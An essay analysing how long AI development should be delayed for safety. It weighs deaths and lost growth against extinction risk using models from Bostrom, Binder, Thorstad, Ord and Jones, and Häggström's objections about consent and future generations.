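The bigger problem is that this calculation assumes AI would lift people out of poverty all at once. AI would instead make incomes grow faster, and they may also grow during the delay. To bring extreme poverty down to 3% of the world's population by 2050, income per person would need to grow about 4% a year, twice the rate of the past 25 years, according to World Bank figures in Báo Mới's *Thế giới có 1/10 số người sống với mức thu nhập dưới*, a Vietnamese news report. Suppose AI raised growth from 2% to 4%, and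 the incomes of the poor grew as fast as everyone else's.

Someone who lives on $2 a day would then reach $3 in about 10.3 years. If the faster growth began a year later, that person would reach $3 after about 10.8 years. The one-year delay sets the person back only half a year because income still grows by 2% during the year of waiting. If this applied to all 811 million people, the total setback would be about 400 million person-years, ignoring population growth.

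More generally, each year of delay means a loss of roughly 1 − *g₀*/*g₁* years per person, where *g₀* is the growth rate without AI and *g₁* is the rate with it. If AI would raise growth from 2% to Amodei's dream rate of 20%, the loss is about nine-tenths of a year. Where incomes would not grow at all without AI, the loss is a full year.

Many poor countries are close to that last case. The World Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today if growth continues at the rates of the past decade. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) projects that if countries stay on their current paths, the share of people in extreme poverty will rise from about 10% to 15% by 2050, adding more than 600 million people. This makes waiting more harmful for anyone AI would have helped.

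But it also raises doubts about how many people AI would help. Mahler identifies 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050. All but ten suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption. Better AI might help a government manage its debt, but how it would end a civil war is much less clear. Using all 811 million people in the calculation therefore almost certainly overstates the loss.

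Ordinary changes in growth can also have effects on this scale. The World Bank estimates that 243 million fewer people would be extremely poor today if poverty had kept falling at its 2000–13 pace. AI would help the same number of people at a share of 30%.

### Published estimates

Published estimates are much rougher than this. *Guys I might be an e acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes its method as "rough napkin math". (The title refers to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible.) The writer had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's case against building superintelligence, but wanted to know how much would be lost by pausing. The inputs include 60 million deaths a year, 40 years until AGI without a pause, and the length of the pause.

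Multiplying yearly deaths by the length of the pause gives 60 million deaths for each year of delay. This equals the number of deaths caused by the pause only if AGI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. The calculation doesn't adjust for the share of deaths that AI could postpone, or for benefits that are delayed by less than the length of the pause. If AI could postpone 10% of deaths, the result would be 6 million.

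However, if AGI is 40 years away, as the writer assumes, today's death toll is too low a figure to use, because the UN projects that yearly deaths will keep rising, to 122.9 million in 2100. The cost of a year's delay would then be higher for any given share.

Multiplying Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day in the same way gives 62 million a year. He uses the daily figure to describe a world that never builds superintelligence, where it is fair to include everyone who dies. When he turns to timing, he does more of the steps, measuring the loss in years of life as well as deaths and letting the quality of those years vary. But his model cuts everyone's risk of dying to roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as superintelligence launches successfully. This amounts to assuming that it would prevent close to 100% of deaths, with no wait for trials, factories or hospitals.

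Bostrom acknowledges that the change might be gradual, and says he uses a single launch date to make the structure of the problem easier to see. By the formula above, a gradual start would not by itself change the number of deaths that AI would fail to postpone because of a year's delay. That number would fall proportionally if AI could postpone a smaller share of deaths.

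## Why would a larger and longer-lasting prize argue for waiting?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put the safety of new technology before its speed. He concluded this even though counting the people who could live in the distant future makes delay look far worse. By his estimate, each year of delay rules out far more possible lives than any count of present deaths.

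### The lives that each year of delay rules out

Bostrom argued that a very advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and use the energy of its stars to support people with happy lives. Until that happens, the stars burn their fuel and the energy goes to waste.

He assumed about 10¹³ stars with room for 10 billion people around each, or 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, a year of delay rules out 10²¹ lives, roughly 16 trillion times the number of people who now die in a year. His higher estimate replaces biological people with minds that run on computers. A star could power about 10⁴² computations a second and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds. A year's delay would rule out 10³⁶ lives. This figure matters only if a computer that works like a brain is also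 conscious, which nobody has shown.

Either number seems to be an overwhelming argument for haste. But almost all of the supercluster would still be there after the delay, so the loss is a tiny share of the whole. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on *Astronomical waste* estimates that share. The universe is about 10 billion years old and changes slowly, so a year's delay should lose no more than about one part in 10 billion of what a civilisation could achieve. That allows for stars burning out and for the expansion of space, which carries some galaxies out of reach. (Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, sets out the limits on what anyone could ever affect.)

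On that estimate, a ten-year delay would lose a billionth of the prize. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same ten years would lose a thousandth of it on average, which is a million times as much.

### How much delay is one percentage point worth?

Suppose the prize is worth *v* a year and lasts *L* years, so that its total value is *vL*. If it must end on a fixed date, for example when the stars burn out, a delay of *D* years loses *vD*, which is *D*/*L* of the total. Now suppose the delay cuts the risk of losing the whole prize by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. This is worth 0.01 × *vL* on average. The loss and the gain are equal when

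*vD* = 0.01 × *vL*, or *D* = 0.01 × *L*

If the prize lasts a billion years, *D* is 10 million years. This is Bostrom's central result: for a utilitarian, one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of about 10 million years. (The exact figure is slightly higher. With the risk cut from 10% to 9%, the chance of success rises from 90% to 91%, and the two options are equal at about 11 million years.)

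The yearly value *v* appears on both sides and cancels out, so a larger prize is not, by itself, a reason to wait longer. A settled supercluster of galaxies and a single happy village would justify the same delay if both lasted a billion years. A longer-lasting prize does justify a longer wait, because the same delay removes a smaller share of it while a catastrophe still removes all of it.

| How long the prize lasts | Delay that a one-point cut in risk is worth | Cut in risk needed to justify one year's delay |
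|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 year | 1 percentage point |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.01 points |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 0.0001 points |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.0000001 points |

Here the prize ends on a fixed date, so a later start shortens it, whereas in the surgery example waiting did not shorten the benefit of a successful operation.

Delaying progress may also delay humanity's end. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* compares two cases. If the sun or an asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, a year's delay replaces one year at the high final level with an extra year at today's level. If our own technology ends humanity a certain time after we reach some level of progress, the delay postpones the end too. We then lose none of the good years and gain another one like the present, so the delay is an improvement as long as life now is worth living.

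In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares hurrying in this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. He doesn't claim to know which kind of ending is more likely.

### When the future keeps improving

The yearly value cancels exactly only if the prize stays at about the same level for most of its duration. If it rises until the end, a one-year delay removes a year worth more than the average. With a steady rise from almost nothing, the final year is worth twice the average, and Bostrom's figure of 10 million years falls to 5 million. The yearly value of a civilisation that spread through space in all directions at a constant speed might grow with the cube of time. Its final year would then be worth four times the average, and the figure would fall to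 2.5 million.

Steady percentage growth would change the result. If each year were worth 2% more than the year before, all the way to the end, a one-year delay would make every later year worth about 2% less. The delay would therefore lose about 2% of the entire prize, and cutting risk by one percentage point would justify only six months of waiting.

Ord doubts that value could grow like this for very long, because physical limits would stop it. After 1,000 years of 2% annual growth, it would be about 400 million times larger, and after 10,000 years the multiple would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. But such growth is much easier to imagine over the next century or two, so someone who cares mainly about that period should be less patient than Bostrom's figure implies.

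Discounting has a similar effect. At a 3% annual discount rate, a four-month delay reduces the value of everything that follows by 1%, so cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of four months, rather than the 10 million years it would justify without discounting.

Economists have good reasons to discount future money, since people can invest money now and will probably be richer later. Ord argues that these reasons don't apply to wellbeing, and he rejects the idea that someone's happiness matters less because they live later. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others received a benefit. Ord's argument seems right to me as a point about fairness between generations, but a government that discounts everything at 3% won't reach a conclusion close to Bostrom's.

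### What if the future is short?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years, the risk of extinction must be below roughly two in a million per century. Many of the people who worry most about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. If it stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect to last only about 400 more years.

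Thorstad uses this to argue that preventing extinction is much less valuable than Bostrom and others have claimed. The argument greatly shrinks the prize, but it has less effect on a decision about a short delay. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity can expect about 400 more years, and a one-point cut in the risk from AI is worth about four years of waiting. If the risk is 1% per century, the same cut is worth about a century. Even in the 20% case, Amodei's slowdown of a year or two would need to cut the risk from AI by only a quarter to half of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

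Thorstad also questions how many people there will be. He reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have 1.66 children on average and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. About 130 million babies are born each year, roughly half a percent of that total, so by a rough count a one-percentage-point cut in risk would still justify waiting around two years.

Thorstad doubts that better technology would raise birth rates by making it easier to have children, since they kept falling while washing machines and disposable nappies made parenting less work. He leaves digital minds out of these projections, and including them could change the numbers completely.

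Supporters of Bostrom's argument can reply with what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Superintelligence might bring this about by protecting us from pandemics, war and other AI systems. The longest futures in this debate therefore depend on another promised benefit of AI besides cures and growth, which is that almost nothing else will go badly wrong once AI works safely.

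### When the wait itself is dangerous

Damon Binder built a simple model of the trade-off between background risk and transition risk, in which humanity can launch superintelligence whenever it likes. A successful launch secures the future permanently, and a failed one kills everyone. Binder asks which launch date gives the best chance of success.

The chance of getting the prize is the probability of surviving the wait multiplied by the probability that the launch goes well. Another year of waiting reduces the chance of survival by the background risk, but it also gives safety researchers time to make a good launch more likely. If they raise that probability from 80% to 82%, the proportional gain is 2.5%. Waiting another year is right as long as this gain exceeds the background risk, and it is time to launch when the two are equal.

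Suppose a launch today carries a 20% transition risk, which falls by about 10% a year. The table shows the overall chance of success for two levels of background risk.

| Years of waiting | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success, background risk 0.1% a year | Chance of success, background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 91.7% | 83.8% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 95.4% | 79.7% |
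| 30 | 1.0% | 96.1% | 73.3% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 95.7% | 66.8% |

With a background risk of 0.1%, the best launch date is about 30 years away, when the transition risk has fallen to 1%. With a background risk of 1%, the best launch date is about eight years away, when the transition risk is still 9%, and waiting 30 years would be worse than launching today.

If the transition risk falls at a yearly rate *λ* and the background risk is *r*, humanity should launch once the transition risk reaches *r*/(*λ* + *r*). It should never wait forever, because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone anyway.

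The best date to launch AI for humanity may not be the best date for a particular government. A state that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would want to launch AI at a 9% transition risk, even if the risk of human extinction from all other causes were only 0.1% and everyone else would be safer waiting.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that safety improves by 10% a year. If researchers made no progress during the wait, waiting would bring no benefit to offset the background risk, and the best date would be today. A pause could also become permanent, and even a 1% chance of this would roughly cancel a one-percentage-point cut in risk.

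Binder also ignores everything before the launch because he assumes the future after it is far more valuable. At today's rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during the 30-year wait, and his model gives no weight to whether AI could have saved them.

### Tiny chances of an enormous gain

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous prize. Philosophers call an extreme case *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger promises you a fantastic reward for your wallet, and however little you believe him, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Bostrom came close to this in a 2013 paper when he claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

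Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, replies that the risk from AGI is not tiny. He uses classes of past events that might resemble the arrival of AGI to estimate how much of humanity's resources AGI could come to control. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16 to 26%. He calls the exercise rough and expects the risk of extinction to be well below these figures. But even a risk of a few percent would be much too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging.

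That answers the objection for the danger as a whole, but not for every measure against it. Anthropic's 14-day wait might reduce the risk by an amount too small to estimate. With a billion-year prize, a one-year delay would be worthwhile by this calculation even if it cut the risk by only one in a billion, and I don't think anyone should trust the calculation at that point. The argument for waiting is much more convincing when we have good reason to expect a noticeable cut in risk, such as half a percentage point.

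### Is a long future worth having?

The future could also be long and miserable. If its average value were negative, postponing it would be good and preserving it would be bad. Milder doubts don't change the break-even point, because someone who thinks the future will be half as good as Bostrom hopes should halve both the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe.

Such doubts may give us another reason to wait. Ord considers the possibility that humanity's guiding values will at some point become locked in. If a delay improved those values and made the entire future 1% better, it would be worth about as much as a 1% increase in the chance of having a future at all.

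Bostrom also assumes that value adds up without limit, so that the trillionth generation counts as much as the next one. Someone who thinks later generations add less and less should use a shorter duration in the formula. If nearly all the value lay in the first 10,000 years, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth a century's delay.

### Do possible people have a claim on us?

The most basic disagreement is whether we have any reason to bring future people into existence. According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would also destroy everything humanity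 could have become.

Others hold that making people happy is good but creating happy people is neither good nor bad. On this view, called *neutrality*, nobody is harmed by never being born, and the second war is worse than the first mainly because it kills about 80 million more people. Thorstad accepts that even astronomical numbers of possible future lives do not undermine neutrality, since zero value multiplied by 10³⁸ is still zero.

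Strict neutrality also makes it hard to explain why ruining the planet over two centuries would be wrong, if the people who lived on it afterwards still had lives worth living. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so most of those people would owe their existence to the policies that ruined the planet. Most people think ruining it would still be wrong, which suggests that future people count in some way. It doesn't follow that we have a duty to create as many of them as possible.

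Neutrality also removes the loss from delay that Bostrom began with. On this view, the 10²¹ people who would never exist because of a year's delay count no more than the people who would never exist because of extinction. Only the effect on people alive now still counts, and Bostrom discussed it in a separate section of the 2003 paper.

Bostrom reasoned that if nobody then alive could live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. This would be a terrible loss, but of roughly the same order as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one important aim among several. If some people then alive could live that long, perhaps because of a breakthrough in life extension, they would stand to gain enormously. They could miss out by dying too soon as well as through a catastrophe, so speed would matter as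 well as safety. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

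## What follows if only people alive today count?

Everyone alive today will die anyway unless medicine can prevent it, so on the person-affecting view, the chance of a much longer life may justify a large risk of extinction. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom tries to work out how large a risk it justifies. When he counted all possible future lives in 2003, he found that reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of about 10 million years. He usually recommends waiting less than ten years when he counts only people alive today.

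### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person has 40 more years to live, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, everyone's yearly chance of dying would stay at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives his figure of 1,400 more years.

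If a launch kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97.1%. At a risk of 97%, the average person could expect 42 years, two more than without superintelligence.

This figure depends on the extra centuries of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because it cured diseases but could not slow ageing, the break-even risk would be 33.3%. If the resulting 60 years of remaining life were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 66.7%.

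None of these percentages is enough to justify launching today, because we could also launch later. With a 50% risk, launching now gives an expected 700 years of life, far more than 40, but waiting for the risk to fall might give even more.

### The best date

In the timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one. These rates are set at 1/40 and 1/1,400 to match the two life expectancies. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate *k*. When *k* is 0.1, the risk falls by about 9.5% a year.

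Suppose the risk has fallen to *p* and we are deciding whether to wait one more year. Waiting improves the chance of a successful launch by about *k* × *p*, and we also get to live the year itself. But there is a chance *m₀* of dying before the launch and missing whatever it would have brought. The gains and the loss are equal when

*p* = (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *k*)

so people should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch once it falls to it. The paper's appendix gives the same rule as a waiting time, starting from a risk of *p₀*:

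wait = (1/*k*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *k*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

If the result is negative, the model recommends launching at once.

With a starting risk of 50% and *k* = 0.1, the threshold is 19.4% and the wait is about 9.5 years. At that point, waiting another year would add about 28 expected years of life, 27 from the safety work and one from living through the year. The 2.5% chance of dying before the launch would cancel this gain by taking away about 28. The table shows the results of launching earlier or later.

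| Years of waiting | Share of today's people still alive | Risk at launch | Expected years of life per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 866 |
| 9.5 | 79% | 19% | 899 |
| 20 | 61% | 7% | 807 |
| 30 | 47% | 2% | 666 |

Waiting 30 years makes the launch much safer, but it is worse than launching immediately because more than half of the people who count will have died by then.

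Binder's rule for humanity as a whole has almost the same form as Bostrom's, but his background risk covers only dangers that would end humanity. Bostrom also counts every ordinary death, which raises the acceptable risk at launch from about 1% to about 19%. Because selfish actors would accept such gambles, Binder warned in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. A leader who would never launch at a 50% risk might launch at 19%, even though everyone else would be better off if the leader kept waiting.

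### Fast progress, slow progress and a bigger prize

If safety progress is slow enough, launching immediately can be better than waiting. When *k* is 0.01, the threshold is 69%, so someone who starts with a 50% risk should launch now. That risk is terrible, but ten years of waiting would cut it only to 45%, while 22% of today's people would die in that time.

If *k* is 0.5, the threshold is only 4.6%, but the risk reaches it in about five years. The longest waits come at intermediate values of *k*. With a starting risk of 50%, the recommended wait is never more than about ten years, and it is zero if *k* is below about 0.024.

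Someone who thinks safety research is hopeless could therefore favour an early launch for nearly the opposite reason to someone who thinks it will succeed quickly. With no safety progress at all, Bostrom's model recommends launching immediately even at a risk of 95%, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years. At 99% it recommends never launching. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, his table prints a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

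The size of the promised benefits matters less than the 97% figure suggests. The next table uses a starting risk of 50% and *k* = 0.1. Its second row roughly matches the case of a 30-year-old who lives to 150, the lifespan Amodei promises.

| Years of life after a successful launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Risk at which to launch, if we can wait | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 6.7% | 20.1 years |
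| 120 | 66.7% | 13.3% | 13.2 years |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 19.4% | 9.5 years |
| 1 million | 99.996% | 20.0% | 9.2 years |

Increasing the promised benefit from 60 years to 1,400 halves the wait, but increasing it from 1,400 to a million shortens the wait by only three or four months. As in the surgery example, once the benefit is much larger than the 40 years people already have, its exact size hardly affects the date, which depends almost entirely on how fast people are dying and how fast the risk is falling.

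### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
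| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting has a large effect because most of the promised years are far away. At 3%, the 1,400 years count for as much as about 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 count for about 18. The promised lifespan is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who discounts at this rate and faces a 50% risk that safety work can't reduce should never launch.

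Discounting favoured operating sooner in the surgery example, where the year of waiting was given no value. Here people go on living ordinary lives while they wait, so discounting can favour a longer wait. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting again favours speed, because it lowers the value of improvements that come later. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if the quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life after the launch is twice as good.

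A *better life* favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point. If life after the launch were ten times as good, the wait in the middle column would be 4.1 years (with discounting but no risk aversion). By the formula in Bostrom's appendix, the wait would still be about 3.6 years even if that life were infinitely good, because it makes little sense to launch at 50% when the odds are improving by a tenth every year.

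*Risk aversion* matters because most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which a life twice as long is about 1.67 times as good, so someone would accept the gamble only if the chance of death were below about 40%. He takes the degree of risk aversion from research in health economics, but no researcher has observed people making a real choice between 40 years of life and 1,400. If most people would be much more cautious about such a choice, the waits in the last row are too short. Even with the risk aversion Bostrom assumes, the launch in the middle column happens at a risk of about 21%.

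### Hurry to AGI, then pause

So far Bostrom has assumed that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety improves at a steady rate. He next separates the time until AGI is available from any pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them, and to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

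In his main illustration, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. If AGI arrived today with a risk of 50%, the risk would fall to 35% after 3.6 months, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. The table shows the best length for a pause once AGI is available, assuming that safety work also reduces the risk by 5% a year before then.

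| Risk if we launched today | AGI available now | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | No pause |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which Bostrom assumes progress will slow down. The model shows that developers should often pause for about 16 months after AGI arrives if the best safety work happens in that period, but that timing is an assumption. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for expecting a burst of progress, but his rates and lengths are illustrative, and nobody has an AGI on which to measure them.

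He also considers what a decision-maker who could bring AGI forward should do. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year before it arrives and again in the five-year stage. If the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years early. If the risk is 50%, the best plan is still to get AGI immediately, but then to pause for 4.1 years. This reasoning is behind his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

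Hurrying is good advice only if the developer then pauses. On the same assumptions, a developer who starts at a 50% risk, hurries and then pauses for 4.1 years launches at a risk of about 19%. If the developer cannot pause, the risk at launch is 50%, whereas AGI on the normal schedule would carry a risk of about 30% even without a pause. The model also assumes that rushing does not make the system more dangerous.

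Bostrom acknowledges that the pause may be hard to arrange and lists many ways it could go wrong. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. But he puts that lead at a few months, while the pauses in his table often last more than a year. Competition could therefore prevent a company that took his advice to develop AI quickly from also taking his advice to pause before deploying it.

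With *safety tests*, developers use the results to decide when to launch. In this version, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

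Even such weak tests help a little. In the example where AGI takes five years, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI is available now, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner, although the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on them. OpenAI released Astra after its testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe, which is a reason to doubt that decision-makers will always do so.

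### How fast do people really die?

The basic model overestimates how many people die during a wait. Its yearly death rate of 1/40, applied to about 8.2 billion people, gives 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. This is because the model spreads each person's risk of death evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will face most of their risk decades from now.

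The actual rate is about 0.76% a year. The table puts it into the same formula, again with a starting risk of 50%.

| *k* | Launch at, with a death rate of 2.5% | Wait | Launch at, with a death rate of 0.76% | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | 39% | 25 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 6.4% | 21 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years | 1.4% | 7.2 years |

The correction matters even more at lower starting risks. When a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, it lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years. Many people who worry about AI would choose a starting risk near 20%, so the simple model's result for them depends heavily on a death rate that is much too high.

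But we can't simply replace one constant rate with another. If people died at 0.76% a year forever, they would never become frail and would live another 132 years on average. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, and the best launch date depends on the rate at that time. If it has reached 1% by then and *k* = 0.1, the threshold is 8.4% and the wait from a 50% risk is about 18 years, still almost twice the original answer.

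We can check this roughly against the UN's projections. If annual deaths keep rising by about 750,000 each year, about 1.4 billion people will die in the next 20 years. That is at most 17% of the people alive today, since some of those who die have not been born yet. Bostrom's constant rate implies 39%, and a constant rate of 0.76% implies 14%. The lower rate is much closer for a wait of a decade or two, but ageing makes it increasingly misleading over longer periods. A better model would follow each age group separately. It would also have to account for the conflict Bostrom describes between old, sick or poor people, who should generally want an earlier launch, and young, comfortable people.

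The death rate has less influence once the model includes discounting and the burst of safety work after AGI arrives. Bostrom tests a cut in the rate to 1/1,400 once AGI is available, so that ordinary deaths almost stop before the launch. If AGI is available now and the risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate of 1.5%. If the death rate doubles instead, the best pause stays at 1.3 years.

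Better medicine would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom imagines that we become confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would bring this about quickly, because treatments need trials and time to spread. But he does not estimate the chance that some other breakthrough would, although it could change his answer more than most of the refinements he calculates in detail.

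### Is this a bargain anyone should accept?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Critics replied with an example in which a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Each person faces the same odds as in a launch with a 97% risk of extinction, so average life expectancy is again 42 years. Under the model, killing 97% of humanity is therefore better than leaving everyone with their normal 40 years, a conclusion nearly everybody would find monstrous.

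He answered that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy. It leaves out fairness and the smaller value of extra years in a life that is already long, so it can't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people at random might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. Many egalitarians would also object to random killing because it would give people equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes.

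This is a good reply to anyone who reads the 97% as advice. It is less convincing as a defence of the timing models, which also support launching at high risk. By the model's accounting, launching at 19% risk in the 9.5-year example is equivalent to killing about 1.6 billion people at random so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Someone who launches a system despite a known risk of killing everyone is also doing more than letting technology advance.

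Parfit's comparison of the two wars also applies to this example. Survivors of the random killing could rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about what comes after us should think the gamble with extinction is worse.

Even a modest concern for future generations moves the date considerably later. In the first timing table, waiting 20 years instead of 9.5 shortens people's expected lifespan by about a tenth but cuts the risk of extinction from 19% to 7%. Someone willing to accept that loss for the sake of future people would wait the 20 years.

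The model also assumes that no outcome is worse than death. If a failed launch left people alive in conditions as bad as success would be good, the threshold with *k* = 0.1 would halve to about 10%, and the wait starting from a 50% risk would rise to about 16 years. But Bostrom also points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If many people survived and lived tolerable lives, a higher risk of misalignment would be acceptable.

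In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach, which he thinks counts only people alive today and replaces what they want with a calculation of their wellbeing. Bostrom does discuss their concern for others, arguing that a grandparent's wish to protect a grandchild by waiting roughly balances the grandchild's wish to save the grandparent by hurrying. But that argument covers only concern for people who already exist. Häggström cares about people who don't exist yet, and Bostrom's calculation doesn't include this preference, even though Häggström is alive today.

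Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept the bargain. He guesses that the average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would be worth a chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95% or even 1%, but would reply with an obscene version of "are you serious?". He offers no survey to support this, but if he is right, the model's assumptions about risk aversion do not describe the people whose lives it counts.

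Häggström's strongest complaint is about consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. He accepts that requiring unanimity would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also calls Bostrom's caveat about the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then say that it isn't his recommendation.

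In reply to similar objections from other readers, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He said it might be one part of a more complex morality, like a bloc in a parliament, and that it is useful to know how that bloc would vote. He also argued that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations, so the view is closer to ordinary politics than one that counts all possible future people equally. But a government can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction, while the model counts no loss from extinction beyond the deaths of people now alive.

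On consent, he answered that analysing the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it. That is true, and the paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But it offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical conclusion after setting aside the effects on future generations. Someone who gives those generations even a little weight has no reason to expect the same advice to hold once those effects are included.

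## How much risk is faster economic growth worth?

Bostrom's timing model measures AI's benefits mainly in years of life, but AI companies also promise that people will be much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept for that wealth. His answers range from about 2% to more than 90%, depending mostly on how much he assumes rich people gain from more wealth.

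### Forty years of fast growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how long to run a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, five times the average US rate of the past 150 years, but each year carries a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. When the planner switches it off, the growth and the danger both stop, and people keep the income they have reached.

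In one version of the model, the planner's best choice leaves people consuming about 55 times as much after 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up", so the result illustrates a trade-off and doesn't estimate how dangerous AI is.

The planner goes so far because of how Americans value their lives. Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing a year is then as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year imposes that loss on every future year but also raises consumption by 10%, so the planner continues. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption, and the planner stops when the multiple reaches ten. In general, the AI should run until

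value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = *g*/*δ*

where *g* is the growth rate with AI and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year of AI brings a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%, so the planner should never switch it on. With 10% growth, the loss equals the gain at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that level.

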